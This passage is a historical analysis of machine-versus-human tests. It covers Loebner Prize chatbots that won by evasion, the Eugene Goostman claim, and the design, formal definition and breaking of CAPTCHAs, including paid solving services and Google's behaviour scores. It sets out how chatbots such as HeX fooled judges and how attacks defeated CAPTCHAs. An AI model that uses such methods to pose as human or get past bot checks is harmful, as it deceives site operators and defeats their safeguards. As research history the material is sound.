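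The ban on trickery kept judges from asking the questions that would have exposed the program. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program, and Weintraub could not think of a method the rules allowed. He first suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. When Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this, he proposed asking the same question several times, which they also forbade. Dennett, who chaired the committee, had warned in 1985 that restricting judges' questions leads people to overestimate what programs can do.

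The Loebner Prize referees could not say clearly what the rules allowed. They considered permitting anything one might say to a stranger on an aeroplane. Under that rule, a judge discussing Washington could ask whether the city had any zoos, but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket. It would be odd to ask whether Washington had many marmosets, but a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo would be fine, unless the referees decided that its topic was marmosets rather than Washington. Shieber concluded that limiting the subject does not make conversation a smaller task, because a natural conversation about one city can draw on knowledge of almost anything. A useful limited test needs a limited task, such as taking down a spoken request to transfer money.

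Shieber also suspected a bias in the scoring. The judges knew that at least two of the witnesses were human, and after the equipment failures exactly two were. A judge who classed Clay as a machine therefore had to class at least one program as human. Mistaking a program for a person did not force a judge to mistake a person for a program.

Epstein replied that two of the judges had ignored the instruction and put only one witness on the human side. Three of the five judges who took PC Therapist for a person had also ranked it above at least one of the real people, so they had not just drawn the line in the wrong place. And since only two judges had taken a confederate for a computer, the rule could have forced at most two errors. Shieber answered that those two errors were his point. Even counting the three misjudgements of Clay that Epstein later reported, the rule can account for at most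 three of the eight errors. The choice of topic and the ban on probing are much more serious problems, because they affected every conversation with PC Therapist.

### People who failed

Clay was not the only person judges mistook for a program. Education Week's *Focus on Technology* (1994) prints transcripts from the third contest, held in December 1993, in which eight journalists judged five people and three programs. Five judges mistook one of the people for a program, and two made the same mistake about another.

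The first of these people had abortion as a topic. In the published transcript, which combines conversations with two judges, the witness agrees that abortion is murder, denies thinking so, claims to be pro-life, and finally admits to being pro-choice, explaining, "I love a good argument." A program with no record of its earlier answers might contradict itself in the same way. But only one judge ranked this witness below Weintraub's program, which won again, so most of the judges who called the witness a machine must still have found the conversation more human than the best program's. They set too high a standard for answering "human", which is a matter of bias, and their ranking was more accurate than their verdicts suggest.

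The confederates learned to adapt. In 1994, the science-fiction writer Charles Platt won the award for the most convincing human by being, in his own words, "moody, irritable, and obnoxious", which worked much better than Clay's helpful and accurate answers had.

### Open questions, same tricks

In 1995 the organisers removed the topic restriction, which Loebner called "horrible" in a letter to Salon (2003). Judges could now ask trick questions or type gibberish. Hutchens reports in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997) that the programs did considerably worse than before. The judges that year all worked in the computer industry, mostly as journalists, so the rule change was probably not the only cause.

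The transcripts show how narrow the programs were. When a judge asked PC Therapist who Muddy Waters was, it produced a joke about people who drink only water. Thomas Whalen, who had won in 1994 with a program built to answer questions on a single topic, tried to limit the conversation by inventing a character. His program played a barely literate cleaner who missed prime-time television because he worked nights, and whose boss suspected him of stealing a radio. It answered questions about the job and the boss well. But when the cleaner complained of a bad stomach and the judge asked if he was taking Pepto, a stomach medicine, the program replied that it had never stolen anything in its life.

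PC Therapist won again. Whalen thought he lost because he refused to use non sequiturs. The judges agreed that his program had the best-defined personality, but they did not count that as a sign of intelligence. They also preferred an irrelevant remark to "I don't know", although admitting ignorance is often the more intelligent answer.

Hutchens, an Australian programmer, read the transcripts of earlier contests and set out to win in 1996 with a program that he wrote in a month. If he succeeded, he argued, there must be something wrong with the contest. His program, HeX, dealt with each sentence roughly as follows:

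1. It looked for keywords and used a prepared reply, unless it had already used that reply.
2. If it found none, it checked for tricks that judges commonly tried, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered with a joke.
3. If that failed, it generated a sentence from statistics about which words tend to follow which, and used it if it contained enough of the judge's keywords.
4. If that failed too, it fitted the judge's own words into a template, so that "What is a glooble?" might produce "I don't know what a glooble is".
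5. As a last resort, it accused the judge of something like bad grammar.

HeX won the Loebner Prize with techniques that didn't require it to understand anything. It never repeated a reply word for word, because Hutchens had found that repetition was the biggest giveaway, and it favoured long replies because they seemed more human. Hutchens also made it simulate typing speed, typing errors and pauses for thought.

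Other entrants used up the judge's time. Hutchens noted that one made a program type so slowly that each judge had time for only one or two questions. In a 1996 conversation that Christian quotes, a program asked the judge for a joke, and the judge refused. The program then told a long joke and started another, and by then three minutes had passed. This tactic is effective when a conversation lasts only a few minutes, because the judge has time to ask fewer questions that the program might get wrong.

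The 1997 winner, Catherine, steered judges towards the Whitewater political scandal, which its programmers had prepared it to discuss. This worked on one judge until near the end of the conversation, when the judge asked whether Catherine needed some water before the next round and the program replied with gibberish. Not every judge tried to expose the machines, even though the rules now allowed it. Another account by a judge from the same contest, Salon's *Machine Language* (1997), describes having "no desire to trick the program into revealing its inadequacies" and growing rather fond of one that made little sense.

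Longer conversations were harder for the programs. In 2006 each conversation lasted 25 minutes, and the programs could not keep one going for very long. Kevin Warwick, a University of Reading cyberneticist and one of the four judges, saw little progress since he had last judged in 2001, according to MIT Technology Review's *How to Be Human* (2006). Loebner said he did not expect any program to pass in his lifetime.

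By 2008 the contest had become a three-party test with five minutes for each witness. Twelve judges picked a program over a person five times, and three of those choices went to a program called Elbot. One more would have given Elbot a third of the judges and, by Christian's calculation, put it above the 30% in Turing's forecast. In a three-party test, a judge who takes the program for a person also takes the person for a program, so the human witnesses are part of the explanation. In one pair, a judge asked the human witness whether there were too many cars on the road, and the witness replied that it was not for them to say. The program in the same pair opened with jokes about religion and computers, and the judge relaxed and began to chat.

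Christian joined the contest as a confederate in 2009, determined to do better. He talked as much as he could and often interrupted. In five minutes with one judge he made 1,089 keystrokes, while the program Cleverbot made 356 with the same judge. The typing switched between Christian and the judge 492 times, compared with 33 times between the judge and Cleverbot. No judge that year chose a program over a person. The programs' wins had fallen from five to none, but the machines had not necessarily become worse. Elbot did not return, so the programs were not the same, but the contrast shows how much a machine's score can depend on the people it competes against.

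### Eugene Goostman

On 7 June 2014, a program called Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, took part in a contest organised by the University of Reading at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges held five-minute conversations with five programs and 25 people, and ten judges took Eugene for human. The next day, the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time.

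The announcement depended on a rule that a program passes if it deceives more than 30% of its judges. New Electronics' *Supercomputer passes Turing Test for the first time* stated this rule as though it were part of the test. Warwick, who spoke for the organisers, acknowledged earlier claims of a pass. According to Wikinews' *Turing test beaten by Russian chatterbot*, he argued that this contest was different because a true Turing test does not set the questions or topics in advance. This was a fair point against any claim based on the 1991 contest, but it does not distinguish the event from the Loebner contests after 1995 or justify the 30% figure.

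Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* records that Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, was among the experts who disputed the result. The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight* contrasted the 30% rule with Turing's original criterion, which compares the machine with a person in the same role. The organisers had instead taken the 30% figure from Turing's forecast. Eugene's score of a third was also well below the 50% needed to match people in the three-party format that New Electronics describes.

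Thirty judges were also too few to measure Eugene's success rate precisely. With ten successes out of 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 51%. Eugene exceeded the 30% threshold by one judge, which is weak evidence of a historic advance in machine capability. If one more judge had answered correctly, Eugene would have scored exactly 30% and the organisers would have had no milestone to announce.

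Eugene's character helped the program in much the same way as Weintraub's choice of topic. A judge could attribute ignorance to the boy's age, odd English to his nationality, and an abrupt change of subject to both. Judges could ask anything, but the character made a wrong answer weaker evidence that they were talking to a machine. The program's developers, Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko, had thought about this kind of problem for years. The subtitle of their chapter in *Parsing the Turing Test* refers to "making fools of human beings", and Epstein's introduction describes the chapter as a light-hearted discussion of how to exploit the judges' limitations and personal styles.

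### Did the contests advance AI?

Shieber had predicted in the 1990s that an annual prize would encourage tricks. He compared it to an imaginary prize for human flight founded in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's lifetime. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first contest. The next contest is only a year away, so nobody has time to invent the aerofoil, and everyone builds bigger springs. After 25 years the organisers conclude that flight has made little progress, although scientists have learned a good deal about anatomy and how birds fly. Shieber argued that a prize works when its goal is just beyond existing technology. His example was the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1959, which engineers won in 1977 without any new basic science.

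Loebner replied that entrants did have time for long-term work because the contest was held every year. He added that even research on springs might have been useful, since it could have spared Mozart a painful ride to Vienna in a badly sprung coach. This is true of research in general, but the contest's record supports Shieber. A programmer who improved a program's understanding of language might see no gain for years, while one who added typing errors or better jokes could win the next contest. Entrants also got no feedback on why they had failed, which made it harder to improve their programs in other ways.

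Few AI researchers took part. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, called the contest an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" and offered $100 to anyone who could make Loebner stop. Loebner pointed out that the contest would end when somebody won the main prize, so he declared Minsky a co-sponsor. In *Re: Turing Test question* (2001), an email to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Loebner recalled that the whole prize committee resigned, after which he made the main prize harder to win by requiring the winning program to handle sound and images as well as text.

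The contests rewarded programs for avoiding questions, hiding repetition and playing characters from whom judges expected little. They did not reward them for knowing a subject well or keeping to it, and Clay's experience suggests that either could be a disadvantage. Ranking programs by how human they seemed also did not measure particular abilities, such as working out what a pronoun referred to or remembering what the judge had said, so researchers could not tell whether a new winner was better at conversation or only at evasion. In 2019, after Loebner's death, the organisers dropped the judging panel and the human witnesses and let the public vote for the best chatbot. They have not held the contest since.

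## Distorted-text CAPTCHAs, 1997–2014

By the late 1990s, programs were voting in online polls, submitting links to search engines and opening email accounts meant for people. In November 1999, the technology site Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. Slashdot had recorded voters' network addresses to prevent repeat voting, but the programs got past this check. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues describe the poll in *CAPTCHA* (2003), the paper that first formally defined tests for telling humans from programs.

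A CAPTCHA is run by a program, so the program must generate and grade a puzzle that it could not solve. Distorted text makes this possible because software can easily pick a word, distort it and store the original as the answer, but recovering the word from the distorted image is much harder.

### The first filters

In *Verification of a human in the loop*, an unpublished manuscript from 1996 or 1997, Moni Naor proposed that an online service should set each visitor a problem before acting on a request. The problem would be easy for people, but the best known programs would often fail it. *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Yampolskiy, 2012) lists the properties Naor wanted. A computer had to be able to generate many problems with their answers, and people had to be able to answer quickly by choosing from a menu or typing a few characters. The problem had to fit in a small space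 on the screen. Programs had to fail often even if their programmers knew exactly how the service generated its problems. Naor did not propose a specific test.

In 1997 Andrei Broder and his colleagues developed a distorted-text filter for the search engine AltaVista, because some people were submitting web addresses in bulk to push their sites up its rankings. The filter displayed random letters, each in its own typeface, rotated and resized. Broder said in January 2002 that it had cut abusive submissions by "over 95%" (Baird and Popat, *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis*, 2002). That figure measures how well the filter deterred the spammers of the day, but it is weak evidence of what the best possible program could have read. Von Ahn and colleagues note that AltaVista only meant to defeat off-the-shelf optical character recognition (OCR), the software that converts images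 of text into text.

In September 2000 Udi Manber, Yahoo's chief scientist, told researchers at Carnegie Mellon that programs were joining the company's chat rooms and advertising to users. Manuel Blum, Luis von Ahn and John Langford set out what a good filter would need and coined the name CAPTCHA. They wanted a test that would resist attack for many years, even if attackers knew its algorithm. In one of their designs, Gimpy, the visitor saw about seven different words, distorted and overlapping, and had to type three of them. Yahoo adopted EZ-Gimpy, a simpler version with one word.

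Baird and two colleagues at Berkeley tried a different distortion that imitated bad printing and scanning. They found settings at which ten graduate students could always read the words and three commercial OCR programs never could. Baird and Popat concluded from the history of the field that the gap between human and machine vision was wide and narrowing only slowly. But nobody had designed the OCR programs for this task.

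### The formal definition

Von Ahn and colleagues begin their definition of a CAPTCHA with the success of a person or program over a test V, which is the probability that V accepts that person or program. V is **(α, β)-human executable** if at least a fraction α of people have success greater than β. If α is 0.95 and β is 0.9, for example, at least 95% of people pass more than 90% of the time. Only an experiment can show that a test meets this standard, and the result may differ between groups. Colour-blind people may do badly on a test that relies on colour.

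An AI problem consists of a set of questions, a probability distribution for drawing them and a function that gives the right answers. Some people must be able to answer the questions, however slowly. A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it answers correctly with probability at least δ and never takes longer than τ. The problem is **(δ, τ)-hard** if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and "the AI community agrees it is hard" to find one.

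Third, V is an **(α, β, η)-CAPTCHA** if it is (α, β)-human executable and there is a (δ, τ)-hard AI problem such that anyone with a program that passes V with probability greater than η can use it to build a (δ, τ) solution to that problem. The definition allows for a program that beats the test, as long as the program would also solve a problem that researchers consider hard.

Yampolskiy remarks that this makes hardness a matter of "democratic consensus". Von Ahn and colleagues had good reason to include the clause. Nobody can prove that programs will always fail a test that people pass, since the human brain, regarded as a program, already passes it. Cryptographers similarly assume, without proof, that nobody can factor very large numbers in a reasonable time. But a consensus that a problem is hard may only mean that few people have tried to solve it. Von Ahn and colleagues admitted that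 nobody had yet published their own image problems as precise challenges, so they could not tell how long the problems would remain unsolved.

They also knew that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. This matters less for CAPTCHAs than for encryption, because an encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades. A visitor has to answer a CAPTCHA within a short time, so a program written next year cannot pass a test that a site gave today.

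The designer of a CAPTCHA must publish how it works and may hide only the random choices behind each puzzle. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore exclude a test that shows either a paragraph from a secret book or one generated by a program, and asks whether the paragraph makes sense. The test might keep out every program of its day, but anyone who got hold of the book could write a program to pass it without improving AI.

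### The win-win argument

Von Ahn and colleagues called CAPTCHAs a win-win situation. Either a CAPTCHA remains unbroken and websites can use it to tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and solves a hard AI problem, which benefits everybody if the designers chose a useful one. The group contrasted this with factoring, where a fast method would be useful mainly for breaking codes. They also thought precise public challenges would attract researchers, as chess had.

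The argument needs a proof that beating the test really does solve the problem. For one of their designs, MATCHA, they supplied an interesting one. MATCHA shows two pictures and asks whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. Suppose that a program is good at this and someone wants to use it to identify a distorted picture from a collection of n originals:

1. They have the program compare the distorted picture with every original in turn.
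2. They keep the originals that the program accepts as a match.
3. They choose one of these at random.

If the program passes MATCHA with probability η, this procedure finds the right original with probability at least η / (1 + 2n(1 − η)). With 1,000 originals, a program that passes 99.9% of the time would identify at least 33% of the pictures. The guaranteed minimum drops to 4.7% at a 99% pass rate and to less than 0.5% at 90%, because even occasional false matches add up over a thousand comparisons. The proof therefore guarantees a substantial advance only if the program is nearly perfect at MATCHA.

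Websites used a different design, PIX, in which the visitor names the word or object in a distorted image. The proof for PIX is immediate because passing the test and solving the AI problem are the same task. This also makes the guarantee weak, since the proof shows only that a program that passes Yahoo's test can read words distorted in Yahoo's way. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged this and urged researchers to look for methods that would generalise. Their definition also does not require usefulness, so the second "win" depends on which problem the designer picks and how the attacker solves it.

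### How repetition widens a gap, and what happens when it reverses

A CAPTCHA can work even when the gap between people and programs is small, because the judge can set several puzzles. Von Ahn and colleagues call this gap amplification. If someone passes each independent puzzle with probability p, the chance of passing at least two out of three is 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

| | One puzzle | At least two of three |
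|---|---|---|
| Person | 90% | 97.2% |
| Program | 10% | 2.8% |
| Person, after the gap reverses | 70% | 78.4% |
| Program, after the gap reverses | 90% | 97.2% |

In the first pair, repeating the test makes people more likely to pass and programs less likely. By requiring three passes out of five, the judge could reduce both kinds of error to below 1%. In general, the number of puzzles needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a small gap requires many puzzles. If people pass 60% of the time and programs 50%, it takes about 530 puzzles to bring both errors down to 1%, which is more than any visitor would tolerate.

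Once programs solve CAPTCHAs better than people, repeating the test favors the programs. Suppose people solve each CAPTCHA 70% of the time and programs 90%. A site that requires two correct answers out of three admits nearly every program and turns away more than a fifth of people. Requiring nine out of ten is worse, because only about 15% of people get in, compared with 74% of programs. No pass mark can fix this, because a program is more likely than a person to reach any given score. The example is realistic, since later studies found programs outperforming people on distorted text.

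A CAPTCHA can fail even while people solve it better than programs do. A spammer's program can try thousands of times at little cost, so a small success rate may be enough. *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2004), by the Microsoft researchers Chellapilla and Simard, proposed that programs should pass less than 0.01% of the time. This limit was based on the cost of an automatic attempt divided by the cost of paying a person to solve the puzzle. If a program is 10,000 times cheaper per attempt but succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, hiring people costs the attacker about the same per solved puzzle.

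To cut a program's success rate from 10% to 0.01%, a site would have to require four passes in a row. People who pass 90% of single puzzles would then get through only 66% of the time. By 2011, according to Yan and El Ahmad in *Captcha Robustness*, designers commonly aimed for a success rate of at most 0.01% for programs and at least 90% for people. The Microsoft group's follow-up paper, *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005), warned that puzzles meeting both conditions might not exist. It added that any range of such puzzles would shrink as computers improved, because people were unlikely to get better at reading distorted letters over the same period.

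### Gimpy

The test was supposed to last for many years but lasted about two. In September 2002 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik, computer vision researchers at Berkeley, had a program that could read most EZ-Gimpy images. By the time they published *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003), it identified the word in 176 of 191 images, or 92%. On the harder Gimpy, it found three correct words in 33% of the 24 images they tested. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly have been from about 18% to 53%, but any rate in that range was far too high for a test meant to filter out programs.

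Mori and Malik's method compared the outlines in the image with stored outlines, allowing for some bending. One version searched for letters first and then assembled them into words, which worked on 83% of the EZ-Gimpy images. The more successful version searched for whole words. This was the only practical approach to Gimpy, where the overlap made many letters illegible even to a person who saw them in isolation. People fill in such letters from the rest of the word, and the program could do something similar because it had the dictionary.

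EZ-Gimpy's small dictionary was also a serious flaw. It had only 561 words, so a program that ignored the image and guessed would be right 0.18% of the time, about 18 times the rate the Microsoft researchers thought acceptable.

*Up to the Challenge* (Robinson, 2002) describes an earlier attack in which Baird and Monica Chew modified an OCR program to defeat Gimpy about 20% of the time. The program always solved the same images, so Gimpy's designers could have stopped it by leaving those out. Malik explained that ordinary OCR had done so badly because it had to read pages far faster than a person can, and that programs without that constraint could read much more difficult text. The failure of commercial software in 2001 therefore reflected what companies had chosen to build, but Baird and Popat had taken it as evidence of a gap that would close slowly.

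Blum was delighted because Mori and Malik had used a general technique. Manber agreed that it was nice from an academic point of view, but said that "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done". The win-win argument combined gains for AI research with gains for websites, although they go to different people.

Others soon improved on the result. *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, by Moy and colleagues, reports one program that read 99% of EZ-Gimpy images and another that read 78% of Gimpy-r images, which had four letters and no dictionary words to help the program.

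### Finding the letters and reading them

Chellapilla and Simard studied CAPTCHAs to find out what machine learning still could not do. They divided reading a CAPTCHA into segmentation (finding each letter) and recognition (identifying it). They then attacked six designs that websites had used. For each design, they wrote special rules to find the letters and trained a neural network to read them, using the same type of network each time.

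| CAPTCHA | All letters located | Each located letter read | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 4.9% |

The last column follows from the other two. A Mailblocks puzzle has seven letters, so the program's success rate is 0.888 × 0.959⁷, or 66.2%. Even the lowest rate in the table is almost 500 times the 0.01% limit.

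The network read letters well on every site, and the differences between sites came mostly from segmentation. Google's puzzle had no background clutter, but its letters often touched, which protected it better than Yahoo's lines and textures did. Yahoo's second version, introduced in August 2004, replaced dictionary words with random characters. This should have helped against dictionary-based attacks like Mori and Malik's, but Chellapilla and Simard did not use a dictionary, and they solved the new version more often than the old one.

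The Microsoft group then compared people and networks directly on single letters. In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005), Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues ran seven experiments with 44 employees of a large software company. Each experiment used one kind of distortion or clutter and increased it until the characters were very hard or impossible to read. The network did at least as well as the people in all seven. When the researchers added small ripples along the strokes of each letter, the network still identified over 99.5% of letters correctly at a strength where people read them poorly, and over 96% at the strongest setting.

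The comparison favoured the network in one respect, since it had trained on 90,000 examples in each experiment and the people had no such practice. But an attacker can train a program the same way, giving it the same advantage over visitors the site cannot train. The lesson for designers was that bending the letters further would reverse the gap. People remained better at finding letters among other marks, so Microsoft added stray arcs that could be mistaken for parts of letters and used a similar design for Hotmail registrations.

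This result also shows that a program's failure on a CAPTCHA doesn't mean it can't read distorted letters. By 2005, programs were already better than people at reading them, but some distorted-text CAPTCHAs still kept most programs out because the programs had trouble finding the letters.

### From thirteen broken designs to 99.8%

In 2011 many popular sites still used puzzles that a program could solve letter by letter. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell built a tool called Decaptcha at Stanford for *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses* (2011) and tried it on the designs of 15 well-known websites. It removed background noise and split the text into single characters. The team regarded a design as broken if a program solved more than 1% of its puzzles, a much easier standard for designs to meet than Microsoft's, but 13 of the 15 still failed. Laptop Mag's *Stanford Software Cracks Most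 Captchas* gives success rates of 93% for Megaupload, 70% for the games company Blizzard, 66% for the payment service Authorize.net, 43% for eBay and 25% for Wikipedia.

The two exceptions were Google's puzzle and reCAPTCHA, which Google also owned, The Register reported in *Popular CAPTCHAs easily defeated* (2011). ReCAPTCHA paired a word from a scanned book that OCR programs had failed to read with a control word whose answer was already known. When visitors typed the control word correctly, their answer for the other word helped digitise the book.

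ReCAPTCHA did not resist machines for long. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) described a Google system for reading house numbers in street photographs. Earlier systems had located the number, separated its digits and identified them in separate steps. Google's system used one large neural network, trained to do all of this directly from the pixels. It was over 90% accurate on a collection of tens of millions of house numbers and 99.8% accurate on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA puzzles.

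Segmentation had been the main remaining defence since 2004, but this network did not need hand-written rules for it, so adapting an attack to each new design took much less work. The website that hosts Bursztein and colleagues' paper now carries a warning that the paper's attacks and design advice are obsolete, because researchers have since found general ways to break text CAPTCHAs.

### Which breaks advanced computer vision?

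Google's system is the clearest case of a broken CAPTCHA coming with a solution to a useful problem. Von Ahn and colleagues had imagined that attempts to break CAPTCHAs would produce such solutions, but Google built its system to place addresses on its maps more accurately. RoboticsTomorrow's *New Computer Vision Project Can Solve reCAPTCHAs With Over 99% Accuracy* (2014), which reprints the company's announcement, presents the success on CAPTCHAs as a by-product. Its success on them confirmed that the system could read difficult text.

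Mori and Malik's work is a mixed case. Their way of comparing shapes came from earlier research on handwritten digits and three-dimensional objects, and according to their web page *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, the same ideas also helped to find people in images. Gimpy gave them an almost unlimited supply of difficult test images, which was valuable when most collections were small. But they benefited from the tiny dictionary, and they acknowledged that flat, computer-drawn words lack the shading and changes of viewpoint found in real scenes.

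Most of the effort in Chellapilla and Simard's attacks went into quirks of particular designs. The letters in Gimpy, for example, were always black, whatever the colour of the background, so a program could pick them out by colour. Yahoo could have removed this clue without any advance in AI. The neural network was more general, but researchers had already used it to read handwriting. Chellapilla and Simard's contribution to AI research was the finding that the methods of the time could identify letters but could not reliably locate them. They learned this by working out why the program failed, and could not have learned it from a success rate alone. Decaptcha, too, did more to show designers common weaknesses in their puzzles than to advance computer vision.

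If designers must publish everything, a program may be able to pass a CAPTCHA without solving the useful problem behind it. Malik thought the hardest CAPTCHA would show several very different pictures with one idea in common, such as a photograph of a woman, a painting in the style of Picasso and a discarded evening gown. If the collection of pictures is public, though, a program can look them up. The designers of PIX therefore distorted each picture, but a program could still pass by undoing the distortion and finding the originals, without understanding what they had in common.

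When Google announced its result in *Street View and reCAPTCHA technology just got smarter* on 16 April 2014, it was already considering evidence about each visitor besides the typed answer. Engadget's *Google's latest Street View algorithm beats its bot-sniffing security system* (2014) noted that the company did not explain what that evidence was.

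## Image puzzles, behaviour scores and paid solvers, 2010–2024

Researchers spent the 2000s writing programs to read distorted text, but by the end of the decade many spammers had found it easier to hire people. Von Ahn and colleagues had not allowed for this outcome in their win-win argument, since a program could now get past a CAPTCHA without AI research gaining anything. In 2014 Google also began letting most visitors through on evidence about their browsers and behaviour, without setting a puzzle. After these changes, passing a CAPTCHA depended much less on being able to solve its puzzle.

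### People for hire

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, studied the trade in CAPTCHA solutions by buying them, in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010). They collected puzzles from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA, and sent them to eight solving services for up to 133 days. Each service passed the images to workers, who typed the answers.

The services charged between $1 and $20 per 1,000 puzzles. The median answer took 14 seconds and three-quarters arrived within 20, fast enough for most websites. Seven of the eight services got 86–89% right. These figures are approximate, because the team had no answer key and treated the services' most common answer as correct. The team checked 1,025 puzzles by hand and estimated this method's error at about 8%. They also estimated that the industry could solve around a million puzzles a day.

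In 2007, advertisements offered workers as much as $10 per 1,000 puzzles, but by 2010 the usual rate had fallen to $0.75. One service published the earnings of its 100 best-paid workers, who averaged $106 a month at the start of December 2009. A month later, after the service cut its bonuses, the average was $47. To find out where the workers lived, the researchers sent puzzles that said "Enter the current time" in 14 languages. Most people retyped the instruction, but 1,583 replies gave a recognisable time, and 78% of those matched the time zone that covers China. To keep Westerners out, one of the services asked new customers to type the Russian prime minister's name in Cyrillic.

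Programs could not compete with these workers. The owner of one service had tried automated solving and called it "a big waste of time". A program written to attack reCAPTCHA solved 30% of its puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, while people solved 75–90%. ReCAPTCHA then changed its puzzles again. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that if such a program cost $10,000, the same money would buy 20 million answers from workers paid $0.50 per 1,000. At a 30% success rate, the program would need more than 65 million attempts to produce as many, and a careful website operator would notice and replace the puzzle long before that.

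The researchers concluded that CAPTCHAs had succeeded in their original purpose of telling computers and humans apart, since nobody had a general program for solving them, but that they did not prevent automated access to websites, because anyone with $1,000 could buy a million solutions. Both conclusions can be true because a person solved each puzzle and a program then used the email account. The website's operators wanted to know who would be using the account, but a correct answer showed only that a person somewhere had looked at the picture.

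Harder puzzles cannot keep out paid solvers, because hired workers can do anything that ordinary visitors can do. In December 2009 Microsoft began using Asirra, which asks visitors to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. Five weeks later, one service was offering to solve it for $4 per 1,000, twice its normal price. Its workers were slower than on other puzzles, taking a median of 39 seconds, and got 46.5% right.

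Motoyama and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA was best understood as an economic obstacle. They estimated that a spammer earned about $0.00001 per message. At $1 per 1,000 solutions, each new email account cost $0.001 to open, so the spammer lost money if the provider closed it before it had sent about 100 messages. The earnings estimate came from a single study of a different kind of spam, so the figure of 100 is only an illustration.

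### The checkbox and the invisible score

In December 2014 Google introduced a version of reCAPTCHA that usually showed only a checkbox beside the words "I'm not a robot". Shet (2014) explained in *Are you a robot?* that distorted-text puzzles were no longer dependable on their own because Google's own software could now read them. The company had started to analyse everything a visitor did before, during and after answering the CAPTCHA. If this left Google unsure, the visitor had to solve a puzzle. In some of the new puzzles, the visitor had to pick all the pictures of cats, for example, from a grid. Later grids used street photographs, in which the visitor had to find traffic lights or motorcycles.

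Most people on the first sites to adopt the checkbox saw no puzzle. "They basically get a free pass," Shet told Wired for *Google Can Now Tell You're Not a Robot With Just One Click* (2014). In one week, more than 60% of reCAPTCHA traffic on WordPress and more than 80% on the games shop Humble Bundle passed without a puzzle.

The signals included how the visitor moved the mouse just before clicking and, according to The Next Web (2017), exactly where on the box the click landed. Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* reports that current systems from Google and its competitors also check the visitor's cookies (small files that let a company recognise a browser it has seen before), how the visitor moves around the site, whether the request comes from a genuine device, and whether the same network address has sent many automated requests before. Google has not published how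 it weighs these signals, but *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA's users, concludes that reCAPTCHA relies mainly on tracking cookies.

In 2017 Google removed even the checkbox for visitors it trusted. This version runs out of sight and appears if Google's cookies do not provide enough information, according to course notes from Rutgers University. *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018) announced the next version, which never sets a puzzle. It gives the website a score for how suspicious the visitor seems, and the website decides what to do, such as letting the visitor in, asking for confirmation by phone, or combining the score with its own records. In signal detection terms, Google measures how human the visitor seems and each website sets its own threshold, so two sites can reach opposite conclusions about the same person.

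A score of this kind is not a CAPTCHA by von Ahn and colleagues' definition, because Google keeps its method secret and no particular skill earns a good score. A person with a new browser and no cookies may score badly. Behaviour scores therefore wrongly reject people whose browsing looks unusual, whereas earlier tests rejected people who could not read distorted text.

### People compared with published attacks

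By the 2020s several kinds of puzzle were in use together. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, examined the 200 most popular websites and found reCAPTCHA on 68 of them. Distorted text and puzzles in which the visitor slides a piece into place each appeared on 14. They then recruited 1,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had each of them solve ten CAPTCHAs in random order. Half knew the study was about CAPTCHAs, while the other half thought it was about creating accounts and met a CAPTCHA each time they submitted a form. With the 400 people who completed a follow-up study, this made 1,400 participants and 14,000 CAPTCHAs.

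Searles and colleagues set their results beside the best attacks they could find in earlier papers:

| Type | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
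| Geetest slider | 28–30 | no data | 5.3 | 96% |
| Arkose picture games | 18–42 | no data | no data | no data |

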